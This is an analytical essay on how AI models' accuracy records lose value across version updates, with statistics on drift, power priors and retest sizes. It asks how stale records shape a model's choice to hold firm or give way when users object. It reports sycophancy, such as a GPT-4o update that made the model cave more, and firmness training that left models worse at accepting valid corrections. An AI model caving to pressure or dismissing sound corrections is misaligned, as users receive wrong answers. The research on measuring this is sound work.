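The first update removes almost nine tenths of the record's value because the test was so large that sampling error was tiny, and one update adds eight times as much variance as sampling did. Later updates remove much less. A bigger test wouldn't have helped much. Even with unlimited questions, the record would be worth only 123 fresh questions after one update and 31 after four.

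The same sum can include undisclosed changes. If each typically moved the log-odds by 0.1, 0.86 changes a year would add about 0.009 to the variance each year, a tenth of what one version update adds. The 0.1 is a guess, and an undisclosed change could be as large as a new version.

### Estimating the size of the drift

A company can estimate *t* from the scores of successive versions. For each domain and each update, it calculates the change in log-odds, then finds the variance of those changes around their average. Some of that variance comes from sampling error in the two scores, so the company subtracts the amount expected from tests of that size. The square root of what remains is *t*.

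Sharma and colleagues tested three pairs of older and newer models on the same 255 puzzles. Accuracy rose from 60.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 74.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 62.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. It fell from 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 47.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The changes in log-odds are +0.68, +0.14 and −0.08, with a variance of 0.154. If the two scores in each pair are treated as independent, sampling error accounts for about 0.035 of that variance. The remaining 0.119 gives a *t* of about 0.34. Three changes are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the older Claude models ran with different settings from the newer ones.

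The subject scores that Xu and Wu published for three OpenAI models suggest a smaller figure. The six changes in science, engineering and medicine have a standard deviation of 0.16, even before subtracting sampling error. Adding law, which has only six questions, would raise the figure to 0.38, almost entirely because of chance. This is why subtracting sampling error matters, and why a company can't get a usable *t* from domains with a handful of questions each.

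So 0.3 may be too high for some domains. At *t* = 0.16, the 1,000-question record would lose value more slowly, but it would still be worth only about 300 fresh questions after one update and about 100 after four.

The model so far treats gains and losses as equally likely, although developers usually release a new version because it is better. Adding an average improvement, *m*, to the log-odds at each update corrects for this. The average over the three puzzle pairs is 0.25. If *m* is 0.2, the best estimate for an AI model that scored 90% four updates ago is odds of 20 to 1, or 95% accuracy.

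This correction is also uncertain. If the true *m* could easily be 0.1 higher or lower, the error repeats at every update, so the log-odds could be off by 0.4 after four updates. That adds 0.16 to the variance and cuts the record's worth from 30 fresh questions to about 21. For facts that change after training, the average has the opposite sign. A company that stays on one snapshot in a field with frequent amendments should expect its model's accuracy to fall and lower the old figure each year.

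### The power prior

Statisticians faced the same problem in medicine. A new clinical trial often follows an older one of nearly the same treatment, and it seems wasteful to discard the old data but rash to count them in full. A standard solution is the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data, which measures how well each possible accuracy fits them, to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 ignores the old data, and a power of 1 counts them in full. *From priors to performance* (2026) explains that the effective number of old observations is then roughly their original number multiplied by the power.

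For right and wrong answers, this means multiplying both counts by the power. With a power of 0.11, a record of 900 right and 100 wrong counts as 99 right and 11 wrong. If the new version then gets 85 of 100 fresh questions right, the combined estimate is 184 out of 210, or 87.6%. At full weight, the old record would far outweigh the retest, and the estimate would be 89.5%.

Choosing the power was an open question for a long time. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the choice that gives the best predictions of new data. For a single accuracy figure it is

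1/E = 1/n + 2D

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here these are the chances of a right and a wrong answer before and after the update. When the change is small, 2*D* is roughly a(1 − a) times the squared change in log-odds. Putting *t*² in place of the squared change gives the drift formula for one update, so the two approaches agree. For example, if accuracy has really dropped from 90% to 87%, Reznik's formula makes the 1,000 old answers worth about 105 new ones.

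The derivation implies that shrinking the weight of all 1,000 old answers is better than counting only 110 of them in full, because the larger set gives a more precise estimate of the old accuracy. The power doesn't need to keep falling as fresh answers come in, since the old ones automatically make up a smaller share of the total. However, Reznik assumes that the old and new accuracies differ by a fixed amount. If accuracy keeps drifting, this year's answers will need less weight too.

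A company can also let the data determine the power, with a high one if the old and new scores agree and a low one if they don't. But Pawel, Aust and Held proved in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) that in the usual version of this method, the old data never get full weight, however well they agree with the new. A company that used it would waste part of a record that was still good.

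Reznik points out that the power only needs to be roughly right. Giving an old record twice its proper weight adds only 0.15 nats of log-loss over a whole series of predictions. (Log-loss is a penalty that grows as a forecaster gives less probability to what happens, and a nat is a unit of it.) By Reznik's formula, giving the record ten times its proper weight adds about 3.3 nats, while giving it a tenth of that weight adds 0.7. A company that is unsure how much an update changed should therefore err toward discounting the old record too heavily.

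### How many questions a retest needs

Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within three percentage points takes 384 questions from scratch. A 1,000-question record counts towards that total at its discounted value. After one update it is worth 110, so the company needs 274 fresh questions. After two updates it needs 326, and after four it needs 354. By then the old record saves the company very little work. (This arithmetic assumes that the retest uses different questions from the original test. Reusing private questions that haven't leaked would show the change between versions more clearly, but any peculiarity of those questions would carry over.)

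Often the company only needs to know whether the model's accuracy is above or below a threshold. Suppose the model should hold firm above 85% and reconsider below. If its accuracy is still 90%, a new test of about 200 questions is enough on its own to put the bottom of the 95% range at 85%. Combined with the original record, the company would need about 90 new questions after one update and about 170 after four. If the threshold is 70%, the range in the table stays above it even after four updates, so the company could reasonably skip the retest.

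Regular small tests are a much better use of money than an occasional large one. One update after a test, 1,000 questions count as much as 110 fresh ones and 400 count as much as 94, so the extra 600 add the equivalent of only 16. A company that asks 290 fresh questions after every update, and adds them to its discounted earlier results, can keep its estimate within three points indefinitely. At *t* = 0.3, this takes about a quarter fewer questions than starting again each time. Covering ten areas of law would still take 2,900 questions per version.

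A retest can also be used to check *t*. If the record is 90% and the AI model has been updated once since, a score of 85 out of 100 is unremarkable, because it is about one standard deviation below the drift model's prediction. A score of 70 would be about three standard deviations below. The company should then stop averaging the old record with the new one and find out whether the update damaged the AI model, the law changed or somebody altered the instructions.

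### Clean records that are too low

A clean record that has gone stale is often too low, whereas contamination tends to make a record too high. Forecasting gives an unusually clear example of staleness because the answers can't leak. The website Metaculus runs contests in which AI bots and professional forecasters predict the same events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be chance. The lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

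For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the outcome a probability 22% higher than the bots did, and a lead of 0.26 points means 0.3% higher. A bot that relied on its 2025 record would still defer to a professional who disagreed with it, although by then a team of the best bots was about as good as the professionals.

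This would have been hard to predict from the earlier results. The professionals led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, then by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 in the next three quarters. A company that extrapolated the average change across those four results would have predicted that the bots would fall further behind, and would have done better to admit that it didn't know what would happen.

It also matters which system a record describes. In Wilson's figures, a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the ten best bots' record would greatly overstate a typical bot's accuracy. On a separate test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about the best models. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes it.

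AI models are improving quickly in general, so old records are likely to underestimate them in other fields too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an eleven-month-old record describes models with about an eighth of the present time horizon. If they double every seven months, as METR (2026) reported for 2019 to 2025, the same record describes models with about a third of it.

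An accuracy record is probably too low if the model is new and the test is old, and probably too high if the model is old and the law is new. Time horizons suggest this direction of error, but they don't measure accuracy. A model that can work on software for 27 hours may be no more accurate on tax law than its predecessor.

### Whether one rate can fit every domain

However, there may be no single rate of decay. Epoch AI found that progress has sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check whether an answer is right. Developers have trained their models heavily on such tasks, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. Accuracy in a single domain can also move against the overall trend, as it did in law for Qwen3. A *t* estimated from puzzles or mathematics may therefore be badly wrong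 for tax.

The effects of updates vary as much as domains do. When GPT-4 stopped writing out its working in 2023, its log-odds on the happy-number task fell by 2.2, or more than seven standard deviations at *t* = 0.3. Under the drift model, such a drop is practically impossible, yet it happened in one of the first updates studied closely. Most real changes are probably small and a few very large, so the ranges in the table are too narrow at the extremes.

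Later updates may also partly reverse earlier changes, in which case the model would underestimate the value of old records. On the olympiad problems that Xu and Wu used, the second update undid more than half of the gain from the first. If developers tend to repair what an update broke, the variances don't simply add up, and a record from four versions ago is worth more than 30 fresh questions.

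These are good reasons to estimate *t* separately for each domain and to distrust its second decimal place. They don't undermine the model's most useful result, the limit on what an old test can be worth. At 90% accuracy, that limit is 123 fresh questions after one update if *t* is 0.3, about 430 if it is 0.16 and about 44 if it is 0.5. A company that doesn't know which value applies to tax law can still see that it will need to retest the next version, even if it tested the old one on 10,000 questions. It can start with a cautious value such as 0.3 and replace it once it has tested several versions in the same domain.

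## What a wrong record does to a policy of holding firm

Until a company retests its model, the model has to handle objections with an old record or none. The harm from an error in the record depends on the steadfastness policy. Under a fixed threshold, the model keeps its answers in every subject where its record is above a set figure, such as 88%, and gives way in the others. Under a weighing policy, the model considers the record together with the user's reasons. A company can also train the model to be firm, in which case it doesn't consult any figure during the conversation.

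With a fixed threshold, a wrong accuracy figure for a subject leads to the same decision in every dispute on that subject. Suppose a model's record in tax law is 90%, but it now gets only 75% of questions right. If it holds firm whenever its record is above 88%, it will reject every objection, however good.

Weighing the user's reason limits the damage from a wrong record. The strength of a reason can be expressed as a ratio, which is how many times more likely users are to give it when the model is wrong than when it is right. The model divides its odds of being right by that ratio. On its record, this model's odds are 9 to 1, but its true odds are 3 to 1. With either figure, it should hold if the ratio is below 3 and yield if the ratio is above 9, so the wrong record changes the decision only for ratios in between. If the woman says that she earned the $30,000 by working in her father's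 shop, the ratio is probably far above 9, since people who received a real gift seldom say that. The model would then yield despite its inflated record. However, it must judge how strong a reason is, which it may do badly.

Firmness is hardest to correct when it was trained into the model. A company can change a figure in a system prompt in a minute, but if it trained the model to stand firm on tax law because an earlier version did well there, it has to retrain the model.

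### What each error costs

Suppose users are right on 88% of yes-or-no questions, their errors are independent of the model's, and they voice every disagreement. Under the odds rule, the model should then hold its answer if its accuracy is above 88% and yield if it is below. The table shows how many right answers are lost by following the recorded accuracy instead of the true accuracy.

| Record | True accuracy | Decision based on the record | Model right in disputes | Cost per 100 disputes | Cost per 1,000 questions |
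|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, contaminated | 87% | Hold | 48% | 5 | 10 |
| 80%, stale | 95% | Yield | 72% | 44 | 70 |
| 92%, stale | 80% | Hold | 35% | 29 | 80 |
| 99%, contaminated | 90% | Hold | 55% | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, contamination has added three points to the model's score. Out of 1,000 questions, there are 104 that only the model gets right and 114 that only the user gets right. Holding firm is the wrong decision, but it loses only ten right answers over 219 disputes, because the model and the user are almost equally accurate.

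The second row describes a clean record that nobody updated while the model improved. The model defers to users who are much less reliable than it is, and loses 44 right answers in every 100 disputes. In the third row, an update has made the model worse in one subject, as Qwen3's did in law. This does less harm per dispute than the error in the second row but more overall, because a less accurate model gets into more disputes (272 per 1,000 questions, compared with 158).

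The last row has a larger error than the first, but the error doesn't change whether the model holds firm, because 99% and 90% are both above the threshold. It would still matter if the user asked how sure the model was. Based on its record, the model would estimate its chance of being right in the dispute at 93%, when the actual chance is 55%.

When a record leads to the wrong decision, the average number of right answers lost per question equals the difference between the model's true accuracy and the user's. This holds however much their mistakes overlap, because questions that both get right or both get wrong make no difference. A record can cause the wrong decision only if it is off by at least that difference, so a record that is three points too high can never cause a loss of more than 30 right answers per 1,000 questions. The loss depends on whether the error crosses the threshold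 and how far the true accuracy is from it, not on whether contamination or an update caused the error.

### How firmness can hide a fall in accuracy

A record of high accuracy can also keep anyone from noticing that it is wrong, because it gives the model a reason to discount pushback. Outside formal tests, pushback is one of the few signs that accuracy has fallen, so the model ends up discounting evidence against the record itself.

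Within a single conversation, the model has little choice but to trust its record, even if the record is wrong. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that an update has lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80%, as in the third row of the table. A dispute is about 1.5 times as likely if the accuracy has fallen, so one dispute should raise that 10% to only about 14%, which is too small a change to justify distrusting the record.

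A company can let its model discount each objection and still count objections across many conversations. If the record of 92% is correct, 1,000 questions should produce about 181 disputes. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, they should produce about 272, which is far too large a difference to be chance. The count alone doesn't show whether the model or the users have got worse, since a model that is still 92% accurate would produce just as many disputes if users' accuracy had dropped to 77%. The company can find out by having an expert check 100 of the disputes. The model will be right in about 35 of them if it has got worse, and in about 77 if the users have.

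The count of objections is much less informative with real users, because they object to wrong answers only slightly more often than to right ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* gives rates of 23.8% for wrong answers and 19.3% for right ones among people who had met with disagreement. At those rates, a fall in accuracy from 92% to 80% would raise the share of answers users object to only from 19.7% to 20.2%, and a company would need more than 20,000 conversations to notice. Checking the disputed answers would still reveal the fall, because the model would be right in about 76 of every 100 disputes instead of 90.

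A policy of holding firm therefore hides the errors it causes if the company only counts complaints or the model is left to judge for itself, but not if the company keeps the objections and pays someone to check them.

A company that scored unchecked disputes in the model's favour would make matters worse by repeating the mistake in Elga's horse-race example. Kelly accepts Elga's point about people who favour their own side in every dispute, but warns that a rule against this could make it too hard to learn from disagreements at all. In Kelly's example, someone in your seminar seems sensible at the first meeting and then defends what look like feeble arguments for the rest of the term. If the arguments really are feeble, you can reasonably think less of that person's judgment. But the arguments will also seem feeble if you are too dogmatic to see their merits. A model reviewing its own disputes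 has the same problem, and a high accuracy record gives it one more reason to blame the user.

Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* uses almanacs to explain what repeated disagreement can show. Suppose that 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate, and that the rest come from a publisher that did no research and are nearly always wrong. If your almanac and a stranger's disagree about one fact, you should become much less confident in what yours says. If they disagree about 17 facts in a row, one of them is almost certainly worthless. You can conclude that the stranger's is the bad one only because you already had excellent reason to trust your own publisher.

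A stale accuracy record doesn't assure a model that it is right to hold firm. The number of people who disagree also matters. If one user rejects 17 answers in a row, the user may well be wrong. But if a company picks 17 users at random and each rejects a different answer, it is much more likely that the model is faulty than that all 17 users are. The model has access only to its own conversation, so it can't easily tell these cases apart, but the company can.

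### Kelly's objection about bootstrapping

Kelly has another objection that bears on accuracy records, though it is to the Equal Weight View rather than to firmness. Suppose the evidence makes a claim only 30% likely, but two peers misread it and put the likelihood at 70% and 90%. They split the difference at 80%, which seems to be reasonable under the Equal Weight View. Kelly calls this bootstrapping, because the peers would have made an unreasonable belief reasonable merely by comparing notes.

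Kelly then applies the same reasoning to one person. If general competence is what counts when peers disagree, it should also count when nobody disagrees. A competent person would then be reasonable whatever they concluded, which can't be right. A fixed threshold has a similar problem, since it protects a model's wrong answers along with its right ones.

Christensen replies that a rule about disagreement only covers how to respond to one piece of evidence. The two peers have responded correctly to each other's opinions, but their belief is still irrational because they misread the original evidence. This is a good defence of the philosophical rule. It also implies that a model can apply its record perfectly and still have no good reason for its answer, so the record can't replace checking the answer.

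### When a community relies on track records

Relying on track records can lower accuracy even if every record is correct. Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community of scientists who estimate how often a coin lands heads, choosing between six possibilities. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their opinion, some with more random error than others. All the scientists can see one another's records, and each then mixes in the average opinion of the colleagues who have predicted the tosses best so far.

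Averaged over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, this community was less accurate than one whose members used only their own tosses. Some scientists did well early on by luck, and others adopted their opinions. Everyone's opinions then became so similar that later results could no longer separate good judges from bad ones. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st round before relying on records, and much less when half of them chose their sources at random.

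The comparison with one model and its users fails in an important respect, because the harm in the simulation comes from people copying one another. A model that rejects an objection copies nobody, and its firmness in one conversation doesn't change its answers in the next. The advice to wait doesn't transfer well either. A longer record is always better for the scientists because neither the coin nor their abilities change, but a language model's record becomes less relevant with every update. A company that waits for more data may end up with a precise accuracy figure for a model it has replaced.

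The simulation may be a better guide to what happens when users learn from the model. If people learn tax law from it, they will share its mistakes and stop objecting to them. Users would then push back less even though the model was no more accurate, and a company that took this as a good sign would be wrong. The simulation doesn't test this, but it shows how shared opinions can make mistakes harder to detect.

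### Training a model to hold firm

Developers often train models against sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users whether or not they are right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, examined what else this training changes. They tested four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, on questions from four datasets. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", and when it answered incorrectly, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right answer.

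Before further training, the four models' average cave rates ranged from 17% to 74%. With the note, they corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. Ma and colleagues then trained each model to prefer keeping a right answer under pressure. This lowered the cave rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12, the model also became worse at using evidence on at least one of two measures.

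The clearest case is Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, a dataset of claims to label true or false. Its cave rate fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell more, by 53.7 points when it received the reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented the same note as their own opinion.

By a rough calculation, this model gained little from the training. Before it, the model answered about 63% of the claims correctly, gave up 91% of its right answers under pressure, and corrected 80% of its wrong ones when given evidence. If users pressed it on every right answer and gave it evidence on every wrong one, it would end up with about 35% of its answers right. After the training, its accuracy before any pushback was seven points lower, and it would again end up with about 35% right, because it would keep many more right answers but make almost exactly as many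 fewer corrections. This assumes that the starting rates, which come from a separate set of questions, also apply to the test questions.

The results varied widely. On PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, the same training lowered Llama-3.1's cave rate by 41.9 points and improved its use of evidence by 9.6 to 11.3 points. Qwen3-8B, which caved least to begin with, caved more often after the training on all four datasets. Training for both goals together worked better, but it still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations.

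Ma and colleagues think caving to pressure and accepting evidence depend on many of the same parts of a model. They listed the 50 neurons that mattered most for each behaviour, and the two lists shared 38% to 90% of their neurons, depending on the model and dataset. They also tried to separate the behaviours by adjusting the models' internal activity. On the one dataset they used for this, 10 of 36 settings improved the use of evidence without increasing caving, up from 5 before they refined the method.

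Larger commercial models may behave differently. The reference notes always supported the right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the trained models became better at rejecting false evidence, which would be a benefit. Still, the result is a serious problem for a company that trains its model to hold firm because the model has a good record. If a later update or a change in the law makes the model less accurate, users will have more valid corrections to offer, and the model may be less able to accept them.

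### Cave and correction rates also go stale

An update can change how a model responds to pushback without changing how often it is right. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and the company published an explanation on 29 April. A cave rate measured before that update would have been a poor guide to how often the model caved afterwards, even if its accuracy on a tax test had stayed the same.

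When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to make better use of evidence on PopQA, its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, but its cave rate rose by 23.6 points from about 6%. An ordinary benchmark, which measures only accuracy, would have shown almost no change.

Suppose a model is 70% accurate, abandons 10% of its right answers when a user objects, and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. Reconsidering helps when accuracy is below the break-even accuracy, here 80%, so the model should reconsider, for a net gain of five right answers per 100 objections. An update then raises the share of right answers it abandons to 30% and changes nothing else. The break-even accuracy falls to 57%, and reconsidering now causes a net loss of nine right answers per 100 objections. A company that retested only accuracy would still measure 70% and keep the policy of reconsidering, even though it had become harmful.

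### Ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to act on a range of possible accuracies instead of a single figure, and to widen the range with every update. For the record of 900 right answers out of 1,000 in the previous section, the bottom of the 95% range fell from 82.8% after one update to 79.3% after two. If users are right 80% of the time, the model can confidently hold firm after the first update but not after the second, because the range then includes accuracies below 80%.

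The model should not yield just because the range includes the user's accuracy. After four updates, the range for the same record is much wider, but the average of the possible accuracies is still about 89%, so holding firm is still slightly better than yielding to a user who is right 88% of the time. A wide range is a reason to look for other evidence, such as the user's reasons or a fresh check of the answer. If there is none, the model should say that the question is close.

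Letting records expire is simpler, because the company only has to stop using a record after a set number of updates or months, without estimating how fast its models drift. Updates are usually the better unit, since under the drift model the first update removes most of a large record's value. For subjects whose facts change, such as tax allowances, the company also needs a time limit.

But expiry also discards useful information. Suppose a model scored 60% on 1,000 questions four updates ago. At the rate of drift assumed in the previous section, its accuracy now is probably between 31% and 83%. That whole range is below 88%, so the model should still defer to a user who is right 88% of the time. A company that let this record expire would treat the subject the same as one in which the model had scored 90%.

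An expiry date is most useful when people forget to maintain a record, because the record at least stops doing harm without anyone having to act. A range widens only if someone enters each update, and a figure in a system prompt can easily remain there after the people who added it have left.

The model can also use the reasons that users give, without relying on the record, but it must be able to tell good reasons from bad ones. All four models that Ma and colleagues tested made less use of a reference note when the user presented it as their own opinion. Gemma-3-4B's average correction rate, for example, fell from 59.8% to 44.7% with the same note. Nikeghbal and colleagues argued for wrong answers and found that models can also be too easily persuaded.

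For the tax question, the fallback could work quite well. If the woman cites a section of the tax code, the model can look it up. If she mentions the shop, the model can ask whether the money was payment for her work. If she only says "that's wrong", she has given the model no argument to assess, but it can recheck its answer if it has enough room to reason.

### Without a valid record

Sometimes a model has no usable record, for example because it is new or because the only test for the subject had leaked. Philosophers disagree about what it should do then, but none of the main views implies that it should simply give in.

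Conciliationists hold that disagreement should often make people much less confident. Christensen, a conciliationist, compares two versions of this view. The first requires you to move towards the other person's opinion unless you have independent reason to think you are the better judge. The second requires you to move only to the extent that you have independent reason to think the other person is about as good a judge as you are.

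Christensen prefers the second version because the first leads to absurd results. If a stranger in a foil hat says that nearly everyone is deluded and disputes almost everything you believe, you have no undisputed facts left with which to show that you are the better judge. Under the first version, you would then have to give up most of your beliefs. Under the second, you would not, because you have no good reason to trust the stranger either.

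Under the first version, a model without a record may have to yield to anyone who objects. Under the second, an objection from an unknown user should have only a modest effect, while an objection from a user who is clearly a tax lawyer should have a much larger effect.

A conciliationist can also consider how the model reached its answer. In another of Christensen's examples, you work out a restaurant bill on paper, check it, and repeat it several times on a calculator. Your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, then announces a different total. You can stay confident, because two such careful people would hardly ever disagree unless one of them was inattentive or joking, and you can be surer that you weren't than that your friend wasn't. This reasoning doesn't assume that your total is correct, and you could have planned it before seeing the bill.

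A model could defend its answer in a similar way if it had looked up the rule on gifts, but not if it had relied on memory. It would also need good evidence of the search, such as a log of the pages it opened, because its own statement that it checked may be false.

Christensen's two thermometer models differ when an agent has no estimate of its own reliability. The simple model starts from that estimate, so it can't be applied without one. The idealized model uses the estimate that it would be rational for the agent to have. For a new AI model, that might be the previous version's record with a wide range around it, which is the first remedy above.

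On Kelly's Total Evidence View, a model without a record should rely mainly on the evidence about the question itself, so it should largely keep its answer if it can point to the provision on gifts. But a model that has misread the provision will also treat the evidence as supporting its answer. Kelly accepts that people often can't tell whether they have judged the evidence correctly, and that they should therefore give a peer's doubts some weight.

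In practice, both sides would have the model check the tax code and ask the woman for her reasons. They differ more if the model has read the provision correctly and an experienced tax lawyer still objects. Christensen would then have the model lose a good deal of confidence, and Kelly would have it lose rather less.
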